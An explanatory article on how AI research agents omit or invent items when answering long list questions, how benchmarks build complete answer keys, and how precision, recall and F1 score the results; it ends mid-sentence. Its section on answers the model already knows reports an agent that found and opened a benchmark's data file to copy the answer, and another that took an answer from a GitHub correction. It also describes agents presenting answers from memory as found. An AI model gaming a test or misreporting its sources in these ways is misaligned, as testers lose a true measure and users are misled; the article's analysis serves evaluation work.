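# Missed and invented answers when AI agents research long, many-step questions

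## What a broad research question demands of an agent

A research agent is a program that answers questions by searching the web. It is built on a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which has learned from a very large body of text to produce a likely continuation of whatever text it receives. A language model can also answer without searching, from what it retained in training, which testers call closed-book answering. An agent gives the model tools, usually a search engine and a way to open web pages. At each step, the model either chooses which tool to use next or gives its answer.

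A broad research question is one that no single page answers, so someone has to assemble the answer from many sources, usually as a list or a figure computed from a list. *WideSearch* (Wong, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a test of large-scale information gathering, gives the example of a job seeker who wants every vacancy that fits a certain role, location and level of experience. Agents mainly go wrong on such questions by leaving out answers that exist or by giving answers that nothing they found supports.

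### The agent loop

In *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026) model the agent as having three possible actions: search, open a page, or stop. To search, the model writes a query and receives a ranked set of results, each with a title, a web address and a short excerpt. To open a page, it submits an address and receives the page's text. The search results and page text are added to a running record of the question and all earlier actions, which the model uses to choose its next action. Between actions, it usually writes notes, such as what a page contained and what is still missing. When it stops, it writes the answer. The full record of searches, pages, notes and answer is called the trajectory.

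This loop does not ensure that the model finishes the task. A vague query may never bring up the right page. The model may rely on the excerpts without opening any pages, which Yu and colleagues call surface-level skimming, or it may open the right page but not use what is on it. It may also stop before it has collected the full answer, which happened often in their trajectories on tasks that required an exhaustive search or a count. Many testers also set a search budget, a cap on searches or turns, which can end the loop before the model chooses to stop.

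### One question and its 719 pages

*MONACO* (Wolfson, Trivedi and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,315 questions from people who were asked to write in a role, such as political scientist or amateur chef. One of them is whether left-wing parties in European countries are more likely than right-wing ones to be headed by a woman. Unless someone has already done the count, answering it means going through the current parties of every European country. Wolfson and colleagues put the solution at 16 steps, with evidence on 719 Wikipedia pages, far more than the 12 pages needed for the median question in their set.

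The number of steps measures the length of the plan, while the number of pages shows how many lookups those steps require. In the parties question, the single step "who heads this party?" requires a separate lookup for every party on the list. Another question in the set, about which Nobel Prize category has the fewest Asian-born recipients, needs only 6 steps but 871 pages.

*MoNaCo* (2026), a summary from the researchers' own group at the University of Pennsylvania, describes two kinds of step in the solution. Some steps are questions that a person answers from Wikipedia, and others are small programs that filter or count the answers so far. An agent has to do both itself. The table sorts the work into four types and lists ways each could go wrong.

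| Work | In the parties question | How an answer could go missing | How an invention could get in |
|---|---|---|---|
| List | Every current party in every European country | The agent relies on a list of large parties, or skips a country | The agent names a party that appears on no page it retrieved |
| Look up | Each party's political position, its leader and the leader's gender | The agent cannot find a leader and drops the party | The agent fills in a leader from memory, or guesses gender from a first name |
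| Filter | Keep the left-wing and right-wing parties, then those with a woman at the head | The agent discards a party whose page uses an unfamiliar label | The agent puts a party on a side that no source gives it |
| Count and compare | Totals for each side, two percentages, one comparison | The agent loses items it collected many pages earlier | The agent estimates a percentage instead of counting |

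Agents sometimes estimate instead of counting. *DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026), a test of 900 research questions, describes an agent that had to rank EU countries by the goods they transport. The agent picked the right countries but could not find firm figures, so it approximated the quantities and got the ranking wrong.

In the parties question, an agent can omit parties at the very start without noticing. The European Institute for Gender Equality (EIGE) keeps a country-by-country list of parties for its statistics on women and men in decision-making, and an agent looking for a ready-made list could well settle on it. The list is headed "Major political parties" and names seven for Germany. The EIGE database covers the EU's 27 member states, six candidate countries, Kosovo, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, but not Switzerland, Ukraine or the United Kingdom. An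 answer built on this list would rest on an official source and could have every row correct, but would still lack the minor parties and several whole countries.

An agent could take a different kind of shortcut on the comparison at the end. In an opinion piece for Euronews, Hermanin (2022), a professor at the College of Europe, asked why most women leaders in Europe come from conservative parties. An agent that found the piece might cite it for the conclusion that right-wing parties are more likely to be led by a woman. That conclusion would be invented, even though the source is real, because the share of women leaders who come from right-wing parties is different from the share of right-wing parties led by women. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that Europe had 40 left-wing parties, 12 of them led by women, and 100 right-wing parties, 20 of them led by women. Most women party leaders would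 be on the right (20 of 32), but a left-wing party would be more likely to have a woman leader (30% against 20%).

An omission can make an agent's answer wrong even when every fact it looked up is correct. With the same made-up numbers, if the agent misses 15 small left-wing parties, 8 of them led by women, it finds women leading 4 of 25 left-wing parties, or 16%, and reports that the right is ahead.

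### One hidden answer, a complete list, or a report

Much of the earlier testing of search agents used questions with one answer. Wolfson and colleagues quote such a question from an older test: "Who is the sibling of the producer of Embedded in Baghdad?" The answer may be hard to find, but the agent can tell when it has found it, and a reader can confirm the name from a page or two.

A list question, by contrast, is hard because of its sheer volume, according to *WideSearch* (Wong et al.). One of the paper's tasks asks for every concert on Taylor Swift's tours from January 2010 to May 2025, with date, country, city and venue. The complete table has 533 rows, though hardly any of them is difficult. The paper divides the work into finding the full set of items and then filling in the details of each. People working alone got about 20% of such tasks entirely right, but several people checking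 one another's work, with enough time, came close to 100%.

The harder part for an agent is knowing when to stop. It cannot tell from any row of the concert table whether that row is the last. Gupta and colleagues say the agent has to tell "I have not found it yet" from "It does not exist", and an empty page of search results is consistent with both. Test makers have moved towards questions that require this judgement. *VisSearch-Bench* (2026), a test of visual search, notes that recent benchmarks place growing weight on coverage and complete answer lists.

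The parties question falls between the two types. Its answer is a single "yes" or "no", like the answer to a simple question, but that answer is only as reliable as the list the agent bases it on, which the user may never see. A tester who wants to judge the work needs the agent to provide the list too.

Yu and colleagues distinguish agents that search for specific facts from agents that gather a pool of pages and write a long, structured report analyzing them. One of their report tasks asks for evidence on whether an airport with 500,000 passengers a year measurably affects its region. A tester can check a list item by item against the correct list, but the airport report has no correct version to compare it with. The tester instead has to judge whether the sources support each claim, whether the report reconciles sources that disagree, and whether it covers what the user asked for. When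 the user wants a section on some point and the agent has found too little about it, the model may fill the section from memory, which Yu and colleagues call synthesis hallucination.

The same "deep research" agent can write reports or answer list questions. Companies sell these agents mainly as report writers, but Gupta and colleagues tested several of them on list questions.

### Missed, extra and invented answers

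To judge a list, a tester needs an answer key, which is the set of answers that the test's makers consider correct and complete. A missed answer is an item in the key that the agent did not give.

- Question: which are the planets of the Solar System?
- Key: Mercury, Venus, Earth, Mars, Jupiter, Saturn, Uranus, Neptune.
- Agent's list: all of these except Uranus.

An extra answer is an item the agent gave that is not in the answer key, whatever the reason. Gupta and colleagues use Pluto as their example.

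- Question: which are the planets of the Solar System?
- Key: the same eight.
- Agent's list: the eight and Pluto, which the agent took from a web page written in the 1990s.

An invented answer is one the agent presents as found although nothing it retrieved supports it. The example is adapted from one by Gupta and colleagues.

- Question: which US states border Maine?
- Pages the agent opened: they name New Hampshire and no other state.
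- Agent's list: New Hampshire and Vermont.

Pluto is an extra answer but not an invented one, because the agent had a source, though an outdated one. Vermont is both extra and invented. An invented answer can also be correct. If an agent names a party's leader from memory and happens to be right, it has still presented the name as something it found when it didn't. A tester has to look at the trajectory as well as the list to tell these cases apart and to sort wrong answers more finely.

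Precision is the share of the agent's answers that are in the key, and recall is the share of the key that the agent gave. The list without Uranus has perfect precision but a recall of seven in eight, because it misses one answer. The list with Pluto has perfect recall but a precision of eight in nine, because it includes one answer that isn't in the key. Neither measure shows whether an answer was invented, since Pluto and Vermont both count as wrong and a lucky guess counts as right.

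### Why an absence is harder to catch

Which error does more harm depends on what the answer is for. One question in *MONACO* comes from someone who wants to cook a Bulgarian meal for a girlfriend who is allergic to eggs and dairy. Missing a dish leaves the cook with one fewer option, while a dish included by mistake could make her ill. For a researcher who needs every clinical trial of an mRNA vaccine started in a given year, a missed trial may be more serious because it can change the conclusion.

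Whatever the purpose of the research, a missing item is harder to catch than a wrong one. The user can check each item in the answer by following its link and seeing whether the source supports it. To discover a missing item, the user has to repeat at least part of the search.

Language models have the same difficulty when they review other models' work. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) planted errors in answer keys and had models look for them. The models detected planted additions six to seven times as often as planted omissions. After Chen and colleagues subtracted the rate of false alarms on error-free keys, detection was 30 percentage points for additions and 9 for omissions, and the figure for omissions was too small to distinguish reliably from zero. They tested only one way of running the review, so the exact ratio may not hold for others.

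A study of medical notes supports this. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) took consultation notes they had checked against transcripts, then removed a fact from some and added or altered one in others, making 500 cases in all. Language models acting as judges then scored each flawed note and its original. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, eight judge designs ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 at marking down notes with added or altered content, but only from 0.50 to 0.63 at marking down notes with omissions. The researchers suggest that the open question of whether anything is missing gives the model nothing to check.

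The judge caught more omissions when it listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note, but it still missed most of them. This method also needs a transcript, a fixed record of everything the note could have contained. A user checking a list of political parties has no such record other than the web itself.

People may not share these machine judges' weakness at spotting omissions. Fox and colleagues cite a separate experiment in which physicians reviewed notes with planted errors and caught omissions about as often as factual mistakes. But physicians have a fair idea of what a medical note should contain, while someone who asks an agent for every political party in Europe probably doesn't know what a complete answer would include, since they needed to ask.

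## Writing the questions and building a complete answer key

A test can show that an agent left something out only if the answer key includes the missing item. The people who write the key therefore face the same problem as the agent. They have to find every answer and decide when to stop looking.

### What makes a list complete

Only some questions allow whoever builds the answer key to be confident that it is complete. *DRNOISE* (2026), a test that puts misleading evidence in front of agents, requires any question whose answer is a set, a ranking or a total to have a defined group of candidates and complete enough records on them. Otherwise nobody can rule out an item just because it seems to be absent. "Which EU member states use the euro?" meets this requirement, because there are 27 candidates and an official record for each. The Bulgarian cook's question about dishes without eggs or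 dairy does not, because nobody has a list of all Bulgarian dishes.

In *CMASS*, Sharifymoghaddam, Gu and colleagues (2026) turned a similar idea into rules for auditing other people's answer keys. They took questions from four existing tests and checked whether a fixed collection of 553 million web documents supported the answers. They accepted a list as complete if a document gave the whole list or its size, or if the candidates formed a fixed group and the auditors could check every one. Otherwise, AI auditors searched for list pages, for candidates by name and for descriptions of the category until they had resolved every plausible candidate. The researchers call this a best-effort judgement, since proof would require checking all 553 million documents.

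In the list questions and totals that Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues kept, about 35% of the reasoning steps served to rule out candidates. They did not treat a failed search as a reason to include or exclude a candidate. It helps to keep the rejected candidates in the answer key, with the reason for each rejection, so that when an agent later gives one of them, the tester can look up why it is wrong instead of researching it again.

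### How MONACO's makers answered 1,315 questions

Wolfson and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania and elsewhere built a complete answer key for very long questions by never asking anyone to answer a whole question.

Twenty-four writers hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, first wrote 1,851 questions. Each writer received a short description of one of 28 personas, seven keywords, and five deliberately laborious sample questions. The samples came from unrelated personas so that writers would not simply reword them. Writers saw no answers or evidence in advance.

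Four workers then broke each question into a plan of steps, using a formal notation they already knew. The researchers reviewed every plan and corrected 14%, mostly because of notation errors or steps that could not be answered from Wikipedia.

Software then ran the plan. When a worker answered one step with a list of French kings, for example, the program put each king's name into the next step to make a separate question about each one. Ten workers used English Wikipedia to answer the resulting 90,773 small questions, of which 40,125 needed only a yes or no and 8,549 needed a list. For every answer, the worker recorded the page, section, and sentence or table column that supported it.

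To check single facts, the researchers had the language model GPT-4o answer the same question and then judge whether its answer agreed with the worker's. If it did not, another worker tried, until two answers matched. They did not trust the model with lists. Two workers answered each list question, and the researchers accepted their lists if they passed two tests:

- Overlap: the number of shared items, divided by the length of the longer list, had to exceed 0.77.
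- Length: the difference between the two lengths, divided by the length of the longer list, had to be below 0.25.

The length test was useful because the matching was loose. An entry counted as shared if all its words appeared in an entry on the other list, so several entries could match the same one, and two lists could share more than 77% of their items but still differ in length by 25%. If a pair of lists failed, the question went to another worker until two lists passed.

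Suppose one worker lists 20 items, the other lists 18, and 16 are on both lists. The overlap is 0.80 and the length difference is 0.10, so the lists pass. Wolfson and colleagues then used only the shared items as the key, which in this example would contain 16 items and exclude the six that only one worker found. Some of those six are probably mistakes, but others may be correct answers that the other worker overlooked. The rule keeps wrong items out of the key but also leaves out some right ones, which is a drawback in a test of omissions. Having a third person judge the six disputed items would be safer.

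Workers could also mark a question as unanswerable from Wikipedia if they gave a reason, and they did so 5,363 times. The researchers sent 2,398 of these questions, where the reason was weak or missing, to a second worker, and the number marked unanswerable fell to 4,083. More than half of the reissued questions turned out to have an answer, so one person's failure to find an answer is poor evidence that none exists.

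Programs did all the filtering, counting and arithmetic on the workers' answers, which removed one source of error. The researchers then checked the final answers by hand and kept 1,315 questions. At the rates they paid ($0.20 for a single fact, $0.50 for a list), the crowd work must have cost more than $20,000, not counting the researchers' own time.

### Four other ways to build a key

The wording of the 900 questions in *DeepSearchQA* does much to make their answer keys complete. One question asks for every country with 1 to 2 million people, a life expectancy of at least 75 and a measles immunization rate of at least 85%. It specifies World Bank data for 2023, which supplies the list of candidate countries, and excludes countries with no immunization figure for that year. Gupta and colleagues checked the keys in three phases. Three reviewers first researched each question without seeing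 the key, and their answers were then compared with it. Where the two differed, the team decided whether the key was wrong, the reviewer was wrong or the question was ambiguous, and removed the ambiguous questions.

*WideSearch* has 200 questions, half in English and half in Chinese, and each answer is a table. Wong and colleagues put the questions through five stages:

1. Annotators chose real user queries and rewrote them until they were clear.
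2. An annotator searched exhaustively for the answer, logging the time, the queries and the pages.
3. Several models tried the question without search. If any of them gave a complete and correct answer, the question was out.
4. Questions that had taken the annotator under ten minutes or fewer than ten pages were also out.
5. The team ran a commercial agent on the question and scored its table both automatically and by hand. If the scores agreed less than 95%, they revised the question or its key.

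The fifth stage checks the scoring better than it checks the key. If an item is missing from the key and both graders rely on that key, they will agree and both be wrong. The key's completeness depended on the annotators, several of whom searched, revised and cross-checked each table over multiple rounds. In a separate study of 100 of the tasks, people spent 2.33 hours and used 44 web pages on average to fill in a table. Since people working alone got only about a fifth of such tables entirely right, a key based on one annotator's search would usually contain an error.

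Lan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) saved some of this labor in *DeepWideSearch* by converting existing tests. Their 220 questions are both deep, because the agent has to work out what the question is about, and wide, because it then has to fill in a table. They made 85 of them from BrowseComp, a test of single answers that are hard to find, and its Chinese counterpart. One original question describes the Chinese badminton player Lin Dan without naming him, and the converted version asks for his competition results from 2010 to 2020. Annotators spent about 30 minutes on each of these 85 questions.

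The other 135 started as *WideSearch* questions. A web agent gathered facts about each question's subject, and a model used them to replace the subject's name with a puzzle that takes at least one more search to solve. Seven annotators checked the new wording, spending about 40 minutes on each question, but the answer tables came from *WideSearch*, so any gaps in them carry over. Conversion also makes omissions harder to interpret, because an agent that misidentifies the subject will miss every row, however thoroughly it searches. Lan and colleagues therefore score the identification separately.

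In *Ko-WideSearch*, Jeong (2026) used AI agents for most of the construction. The 228 questions are in Korean, and each asks for a closed set, one with official boundaries and an authoritative list, such as the teams in a season. The harder questions pair each member of one set with each member of another. For example, one asks who won the top post in each of Korea's 17 provinces and metropolitan cities in two successive local elections. The table must have 34 rows, so a missing row is easy to spot.

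A builder agent searches the web and writes the table, which then has to pass three gates:

- Memory: a model without search tries to reproduce the table. If it gets half the cells or more, the table is out.
- Completeness: an agent from a different model family compiles the list again from the question alone. The two lists must reach an F1 of at least 0.7 (F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here measuring how far the lists agree).
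- Details: another pass looks up each detail afresh. A column is dropped if fewer than 60% of its values agree, and at least one must survive.

The completeness gate is fairly loose. Two lists of 20 items pass even if they share only 14, so each list has six items that the other lacks. Two agents can also agree perfectly because both copied the same incomplete page. Jeong calls the gate a proxy for completeness and had a native speaker check a sample of the tables. The sets' official boundaries probably do more to ensure completeness than the threshold does.

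| Test | Size | Form of answer | Sources | Main check on the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *MONACO* | 1,315 questions | List, number, or yes/no | English Wikipedia | Two workers agree on each list |
| *DeepSearchQA* | 900 questions | Single answer or set | Live web, often a named source and year | Three reviewers research the answer independently |
| *WideSearch* | 200 questions, English and Chinese | Table | Live web | Several annotators search and cross-check |
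| *DeepWideSearch* | 220 questions, English and Chinese | Table about a subject the agent must identify | Live web | Annotators check new questions; some tables reused |
| *Ko-WideSearch* | 228 questions, Korean | Table | Live web | A second agent compiles the list again |

### What each choice costs

People ask natural questions because they want the answer, and they seldom define their terms. Wolfson and colleagues had 18 graduate students guess whether a person or a machine had written questions from nine tests. The students attributed 20% of the *MONACO* questions to a machine, against 7% for a set of real search-engine queries, and they rated *MONACO* as much more natural than the tests that machines had partly written. But one *MONACO* question asks which museums house "the most famous paintings" by each of "the leading French Impressionists". To write an answer key for it, someone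 has to decide which Impressionists were leading and which paintings are the most famous.

The researchers respond to this kind of objection by saying that list questions are unambiguous given English Wikipedia. That holds for an agent that searches only Wikipedia. An agent on the open web may find a Chilean vegan dish that Wikipedia doesn't include, and a tester using the key will mark it wrong. To avoid this, the tester should either tell the agent which source the answers must come from or check the extra answers by hand.

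Constructed questions avoid much of this, and their makers can set the difficulty, as Jeong does by adding columns or crossing two sets. But these questions are less like the ones people ask, and Lan and colleagues concede that the paths to their answers differ somewhat from those in real searches. A question that names its source, as many in *DeepSearchQA* do, is easier to score, but the agent doesn't have to find out where a complete list might be. An agent could do well on such questions and still settle for a poor list when the source isn't named.

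Testers can have agents search the live web or a fixed set of documents. On the live web, pages and search rankings change, so an agent's score can move even though the agent has not changed. With fixed documents, every agent searches the same material, and testers know exactly what was there to find. BrowseComp-Plus uses about 100,000 documents, selected with its questions in mind. The collection in *CMASS* is about 5,500 times larger, and its compilers had no test questions in mind, but few list questions can be carried over to it. Of the 900 questions in *DeepSearchQA*, 71 made it into the final set, and only 31 of those kept both their wording and their answer. Most of the lost questions may have had nothing wrong with them, since an answer can be correct even when the collection lacks a document needed to verify it.

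Single answers are the easiest to score but the worst at revealing omissions. A guess at the question about women heading left-wing and right-wing parties has an even chance of being right. Totals are a little better, but as Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues point out, different or incomplete sets can give the same number. An agent that misses three parties and wrongly includes three others will report the correct count. About 45% of *MONACO* questions involve a step such as finding a maximum or an average, which can also hide missing items. Because Wolfson and colleagues published the intermediate answers, a tester can require the agent to return its list and compare it with theirs.

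### How a faulty key distorts the scores

Suppose a question has exactly 20 correct answers today, and an agent gives all 20 and nothing else. The agent deserves full marks. The table shows the score it would get if graded against answer keys with various faults.

| State of the key | Precision | Recall | What the agent seems to have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100% | 100% | Answered perfectly |
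| Lacks 4 of the 20 answers | 80% | 100% | Invented four answers |
| Has all 20 and 4 wrong ones | 100% | 83% | Missed four answers |
| Has 4 answers that others have since replaced | 80% | 80% | Missed four and invented four |
| Has 25 answers, from a broader reading of the question | 100% | 80% | Missed five answers |

An incomplete key does the most harm when a test measures omissions. An agent that found only the 16 answers in the key would score 100% on both measures and beat the agent that found all 20. If the key's makers and the agent both relied on the same popular list, they would tend to miss the same obscure items, and the test would not detect those omissions.

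Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues found such faults in the four published tests they audited. Some answers had gone out of date, and others had been wrong or incomplete from the start. They also found that a key built from Wikipedia can omit qualifying items, so a wider search changes the count even though the facts are the same. They changed the answer to 6 of the 71 *DeepSearchQA* questions they kept. That is not an error rate, because some answers changed when the questions were reworded, and the 71 are far from a random sample.

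Formatting differences can also produce false errors. When Jeong compared values from two sources, a simple program treated "12,742 km" and "12742" as different, and did the same with a range of years and the matching full dates. This would have led Jeong to discard sound columns while building the key and to mark correct answers wrong while scoring. Jeong replaced it with a program that allows for units, separators and the precision of dates, and used the new program for both tasks.

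It can be hard to tell from one result whether the question was ambiguous or the agent was careless, but ambiguous wording produces a pattern across several results. If good agents repeatedly give the same extra items, or repeatedly leave out the same ones, the tester should reread the question before blaming the agents. The tester should also check every extra item, repeated or not, since each is either an agent's error or a correct answer missing from the key.

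Before any agent takes the test, the key's makers can look for gaps by having a person or another agent compile the list again without seeing the key, as Gupta and colleagues did and as Jeong did. The makers can then investigate every difference between the two lists.

### Answers that change over time

Even a perfect key goes out of date. Wolfson and colleagues labeled each *MONACO* question by how long they expected its answer to last:

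- 49.8% have answers that should stay the same.
- 34.1% have answers that should change every few years.
- 16.1% have answers that should change every year.

About 210 of the 1,315 answers will probably be out of date within a year, and about 450 more within a few years. An agent that searches well will find the new facts and lose marks for reporting them, while a model that answers from old training data may match the old key. The researchers published the date of every answer, so a tester can drop the questions that have probably expired or ask for the answer as of the original date.

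Other test makers try to keep answers from going out of date. Wong and colleagues chose questions whose answers should not change, and Gupta and colleagues tied theirs to dated or fixed sources. Jeong adds a date to any question whose details are likely to change, such as one about the fleets of Korea's nine low-cost airlines as of June 2026.

A date fixes the right answer, but the web pages that support it can still change. An airline's website normally shows the current fleet, so an agent that runs the test a year later may have to find an archived page. Gupta and colleagues warn that a key can become outdated when a website disappears or changes substantially, and say their test will need periodic manual review. A tester can make that review much easier by saving a copy of each supporting page when writing the key.

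### Answers the model already knows

A model may have seen a test question, or the facts behind it, during training. It can then give a complete list without searching properly, which raises precision and recall and hides the omissions the test was meant to expose.

Filters for removing questions that models can answer from memory differ in strictness. *WideSearch* dropped a question only if a model could answer it completely from memory, so one that a model could answer 90% of would have stayed in. *Ko-WideSearch* drops a table once a model can fill in half of its cells from memory. Both filters become less effective over time because they reflect what models could answer when the check was run.

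On the *DeepSearchQA* questions in *CMASS*, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol gave exactly the right set of answers 90.1% of the time with search and 70.4% without it. Memorized test questions cannot easily explain all of the score without search, since fewer than half of these questions kept their original form. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues note that such results do not distinguish remembered questions from general knowledge and inference. In either case, the practical step for a tester is to run the model without search first and treat the questions it gets right as weak evidence of its ability to search.

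An agent can also find a test's published answers while taking it. *Glasseek* (2026), a report on training and testing search agents, reproduces the record of an agent that suspected its question came from a public test called DeepHalluBench. The agent looked for the test's data file, opened it and found the question with its answer. Checking whether the model can answer without search would not catch this, since the model did not know the answer beforehand. The trajectory would show it, so a tester should search trajectories for the test's name and for the sites that host its data, and block those sites where possible.

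Test makers can also withhold answers or evidence. Jeong releases the *Ko-WideSearch* data only on request, to keep it off the pages that agents search. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues publish their questions and answers but hold back the step-by-step evidence. Withholding an answer key prevents outsiders from correcting it, but corrections can leak answers too. In another case in *Glasseek*, an agent found a public discussion on the code-sharing site GitHub in which someone had corrected a BrowseComp answer, and it took the corrected answer from there.

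## Scoring an answer list

A tester can score a list against an answer key from three counts: how many answers the agent gave, how many the key contains, and how many appear in both. Testers combine these counts in different ways, and the choice affects which errors show up in the score and whether an agent gains by guessing.

### Precision, recall and F1

Let s be the number of different answers the agent gave, g the number in the key, and c the number of the agent's answers that match the key. Then:

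- Precision = c / s
- Recall = c / g
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2c / (s + g)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays closer to the lower of the two than an ordinary average does. An agent with a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.1 has an ordinary average of 0.55 but an F1 of 0.18.

OpenRouter, which sells access to many language models through one service, published an example run in *DeepSearchQA search results on OpenRouter* (2026) that shows the arithmetic. The agent had to name the universities that appeared in all three of these QS rankings for 2021: the world's top 20, the US top ten and the world's top ten for arts and humanities. The answer key lists five universities: Columbia, Harvard, Princeton, Stanford and Yale. The agent never searched separately for the US ranking. It answered Harvard and Yale, and gave its confidence as 55%.

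Here c is 2, s is 2 and g is 5. Both answers were right, so precision is 2/2, or 1. The list missed three of the five correct answers, so recall is 2/5, or 0.4. F1 is 4/7, or 0.57. OpenRouter scored the list zero because it gives credit only for complete lists.

If an agent gives no answers, precision is zero divided by zero. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, point out that F1 computed from counts is still defined and equals zero. A tester who averages precision across questions must decide how to score empty answer lists, because leaving them out makes an agent that often gives up look more precise.

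### Two different failures with the same F1

Suppose an answer key has 10 answers. One agent finds 5 of them and lists no wrong ones, so its F1 is 10/15, or 0.67. Another finds all 10 but also lists 10 wrong ones, so its F1 is 20/30, which is also 0.67. The first agent's user is missing half the answers and can't tell which ones, while the second agent's user has every answer but must find and remove the 10 wrong ones.

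The number of missed answers is m = g − c, and the number of extra answers is e = s − c. Substituting these into the formula gives:

- F1 = 2c / (2c + m + e)
- 1 − F1 = (m + e) / (2c + m + e)

Within a question, a missed answer and an extra answer lower the score equally, and a tester can divide the loss between them exactly. Omissions account for m / (2c + m + e) and extras for e / (2c + m + e). In the university run, the whole loss of 3/7 comes from omissions. A tester can average each part over all the questions in a test, and the two averages add up to the total loss.

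Dividing the loss between missed and extra answers needs care when a question has a single answer. If the agent names the wrong person, it has missed the right one and added an extra one, so m and e are both 1 and each accounts for half the loss. If it replies that it found nothing, m is 1 and e is 0, so the score is still zero but the whole loss counts as an omission. A wrong answer inside a list, such as Cornell where the key has Columbia, also counts as both a missed and an extra answer. A tester who wants to know which kind of error lowers an agent's score more should therefore report single-answer questions separately.

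### Full-match rate and the four classes in DeepSearchQA

The full-match rate is the share of questions on which the agent gave every answer in the key and nothing else. It is easy to explain, and it suits a user who will rely on the list without checking it. But it scores a list missing one answer the same as a list with no correct answers, and OpenRouter warns that full-match scores run low and that small differences between search engines are noisy. OpenRouter ran some configurations on 100 questions and others on all 900. For a full-match rate of 75%, the 95% margin of error is about 8.5 points either way on 100 questions and about 3 points on 900.

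Gupta and colleagues report F1 together with a classification of each response into one of four classes.

| Class | Missed answers | Extra answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fully correct | None | None |
| Correct with extraneous answers | None | At least one |
| Partially correct | Some, but not all | Any number, including none |
| Fully incorrect | All | Any number, including none |

Only the second class contains a single kind of error, which Gupta and colleagues call hedging, where the agent finds every correct answer but also adds wrong ones. The "partially correct" class mixes missed answers with added ones. It includes both an agent that finds 9 of 10 answers and adds nothing, and one that finds a single answer and adds 30 wrong ones. The paper's results table omits this class, so readers have to subtract the other three from 100% to get its size. Splitting it into responses that only missed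 answers and responses that also added wrong ones would be more informative.

"Fully incorrect" has a similar problem because, on a single-answer question, it covers both a wrong answer and a statement that no answer exists, although a user would probably prefer the statement. The grading instructions in *AgentGym2* (2026), a set of tests for agents, separate the two with a grade called "not attempted". If the correct answer is Malia and Sasha Obama, "I don't know" gets that grade. But "Malia", which omits a name, and "Malia, Sasha, and Susan", which adds a wrong one, both get "incorrect".

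A program that only applies the F1 formula will give higher DeepSearchQA scores than Gupta and colleagues do, because it gives partial credit for hedged answers to single-answer questions. For example, if an agent is asked for the capital of Australia and answers "Canberra or Sydney", its precision is 0.5, its recall is 1 and its F1 is 0.67 by the formula. Gupta and colleagues treat such an answer as a failure and say that F1 on a single-answer question is always 1 or 0.

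### Scoring a table by row and by cell

When the answer is a table, the tester has to choose what counts as one answer. Wong and colleagues calculate F1 twice, counting each row as an answer for row F1 and each cell as an answer for item F1. They also report a success rate, which is the share of tables that match the reference table completely.

The scoring program pairs up rows from the tables using columns that identify each row, such as the date in the table of Taylor Swift concerts, and then compares the cells of each pair. A response that isn't a valid table, or has the wrong columns, scores zero, so an agent can find the right facts and still score zero because it formatted its answer badly.

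A run in *WideSearch search results on OpenRouter* (2026) shows how far the scores can differ. The agent had to list the abortion clinics that operated in 2024 within 65 miles of a street in Fresno, California, with each one's county, address, phone number and Saturday hours. The answer key has 30 cells, in 6 rows of 5. The agent found three of the clinics and got the Saturday hours wrong for one of them.

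- Item F1: 14 of the agent's 15 cells are right, so F1 is 28 / (15 + 30), or 62%.
- Row F1: 2 of its 3 rows are entirely right, so F1 is 4 / (3 + 6), or 44%.
- Success rate: the table does not match, so the result is zero.

The agent missed 16 cells and added 1. Fifteen of the missed cells belong to the three clinics it left out. The other is the wrong Saturday entry, which counts as both missed and extra. Item F1 also gives full credit for easy cells, such as the county column in a list of clinics around Fresno. Row F1 is closer to what most users need, since a listing with the wrong opening hours may be little use to someone planning a visit.

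Agents rarely get a large table entirely right, even when they make few mistakes. If each cell has a 98% chance of being right and the cells are independent, the chance that a 50-cell table is entirely right is 0.98 to the power of 50, or 36%. The tables of Wong and colleagues are much larger, averaging about 940 cells for the English questions and 2,000 for the Chinese ones. At 940 cells, an agent would need 99.93% accuracy per cell to get half its tables entirely right.

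In practice, errors in different cells aren't independent. An agent that misreads one column heading may get the whole column wrong. When errors cluster like this, more tables are free of errors than a calculation that assumes independence would predict. Table size still affects full-match rates so much that rates from tests with short lists and tests with long tables are not comparable.

Agents also give different answers when they repeat a task. Wong and colleagues ran each question four times and summarized the runs in three ways:

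- Avg@4: the average score over the four runs.
- Pass@4: the share of questions on which at least one run produced a perfect table.
- Max@4: the best F1 of the four runs on each question, averaged over the questions.

A user who runs the agent once can expect the Avg@4 score. The other two scores measure what the agent can do at its best, and they rise with the number of runs even if the agent doesn't improve. If runs are independent, an agent that succeeds 5% of the time has a Pass@4 of 18.5%. A user without the answer key also can't be sure which of the four tables is best.

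### Averaging over questions

Most of these tests calculate F1 for each question and then average the results, which gives a different figure from combining average precision and average recall into one F1. On *MONACO*, Wolfson and colleagues report an average precision of 68.1% and an average recall of 59.5% for OpenAI's o3. These combine to an F1 of 63.5%, but the average of the per-question F1 scores is 61.2%.

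The difference can be much larger. Suppose an agent gives only one answer, which is correct, to a question with 10 answers in the key, and gives 10 candidates, including the right one, to a question with one answer in the key. Its F1 is 0.18 on each question, so its average F1 is 0.18. But its average precision and average recall are both 0.55, which combine to an F1 of 0.55. The high precision on the first question makes up for the low precision on the second, though the agent did badly on both.

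*Macro F1 and Macro F1* (2019), a note on programs that sort items into categories, shows that combined F1 and averaged F1 can differ by as much as 0.5. Combined F1 is never the lower of the two, so comparing one agent's combined F1 with another's averaged F1 will tend to favor the first agent.

A tester could also pool the counts from all the questions and calculate a single F1, which Lipton and colleagues call micro F1. Pooling gives long lists most of the weight. An agent that listed all 533 Taylor Swift concerts correctly but gave a wrong answer to each of ten single-answer questions would have a pooled F1 of 98% and an average F1 of 9%. The average is the better choice if each question stands for one user's request.

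### When a guess raises the score

An agent often has a candidate it isn't sure about. Suppose its list already has c correct answers out of s, and the candidate has a probability p of being right. If the agent adds it, the list grows by one answer and the expected number of correct answers grows by p:

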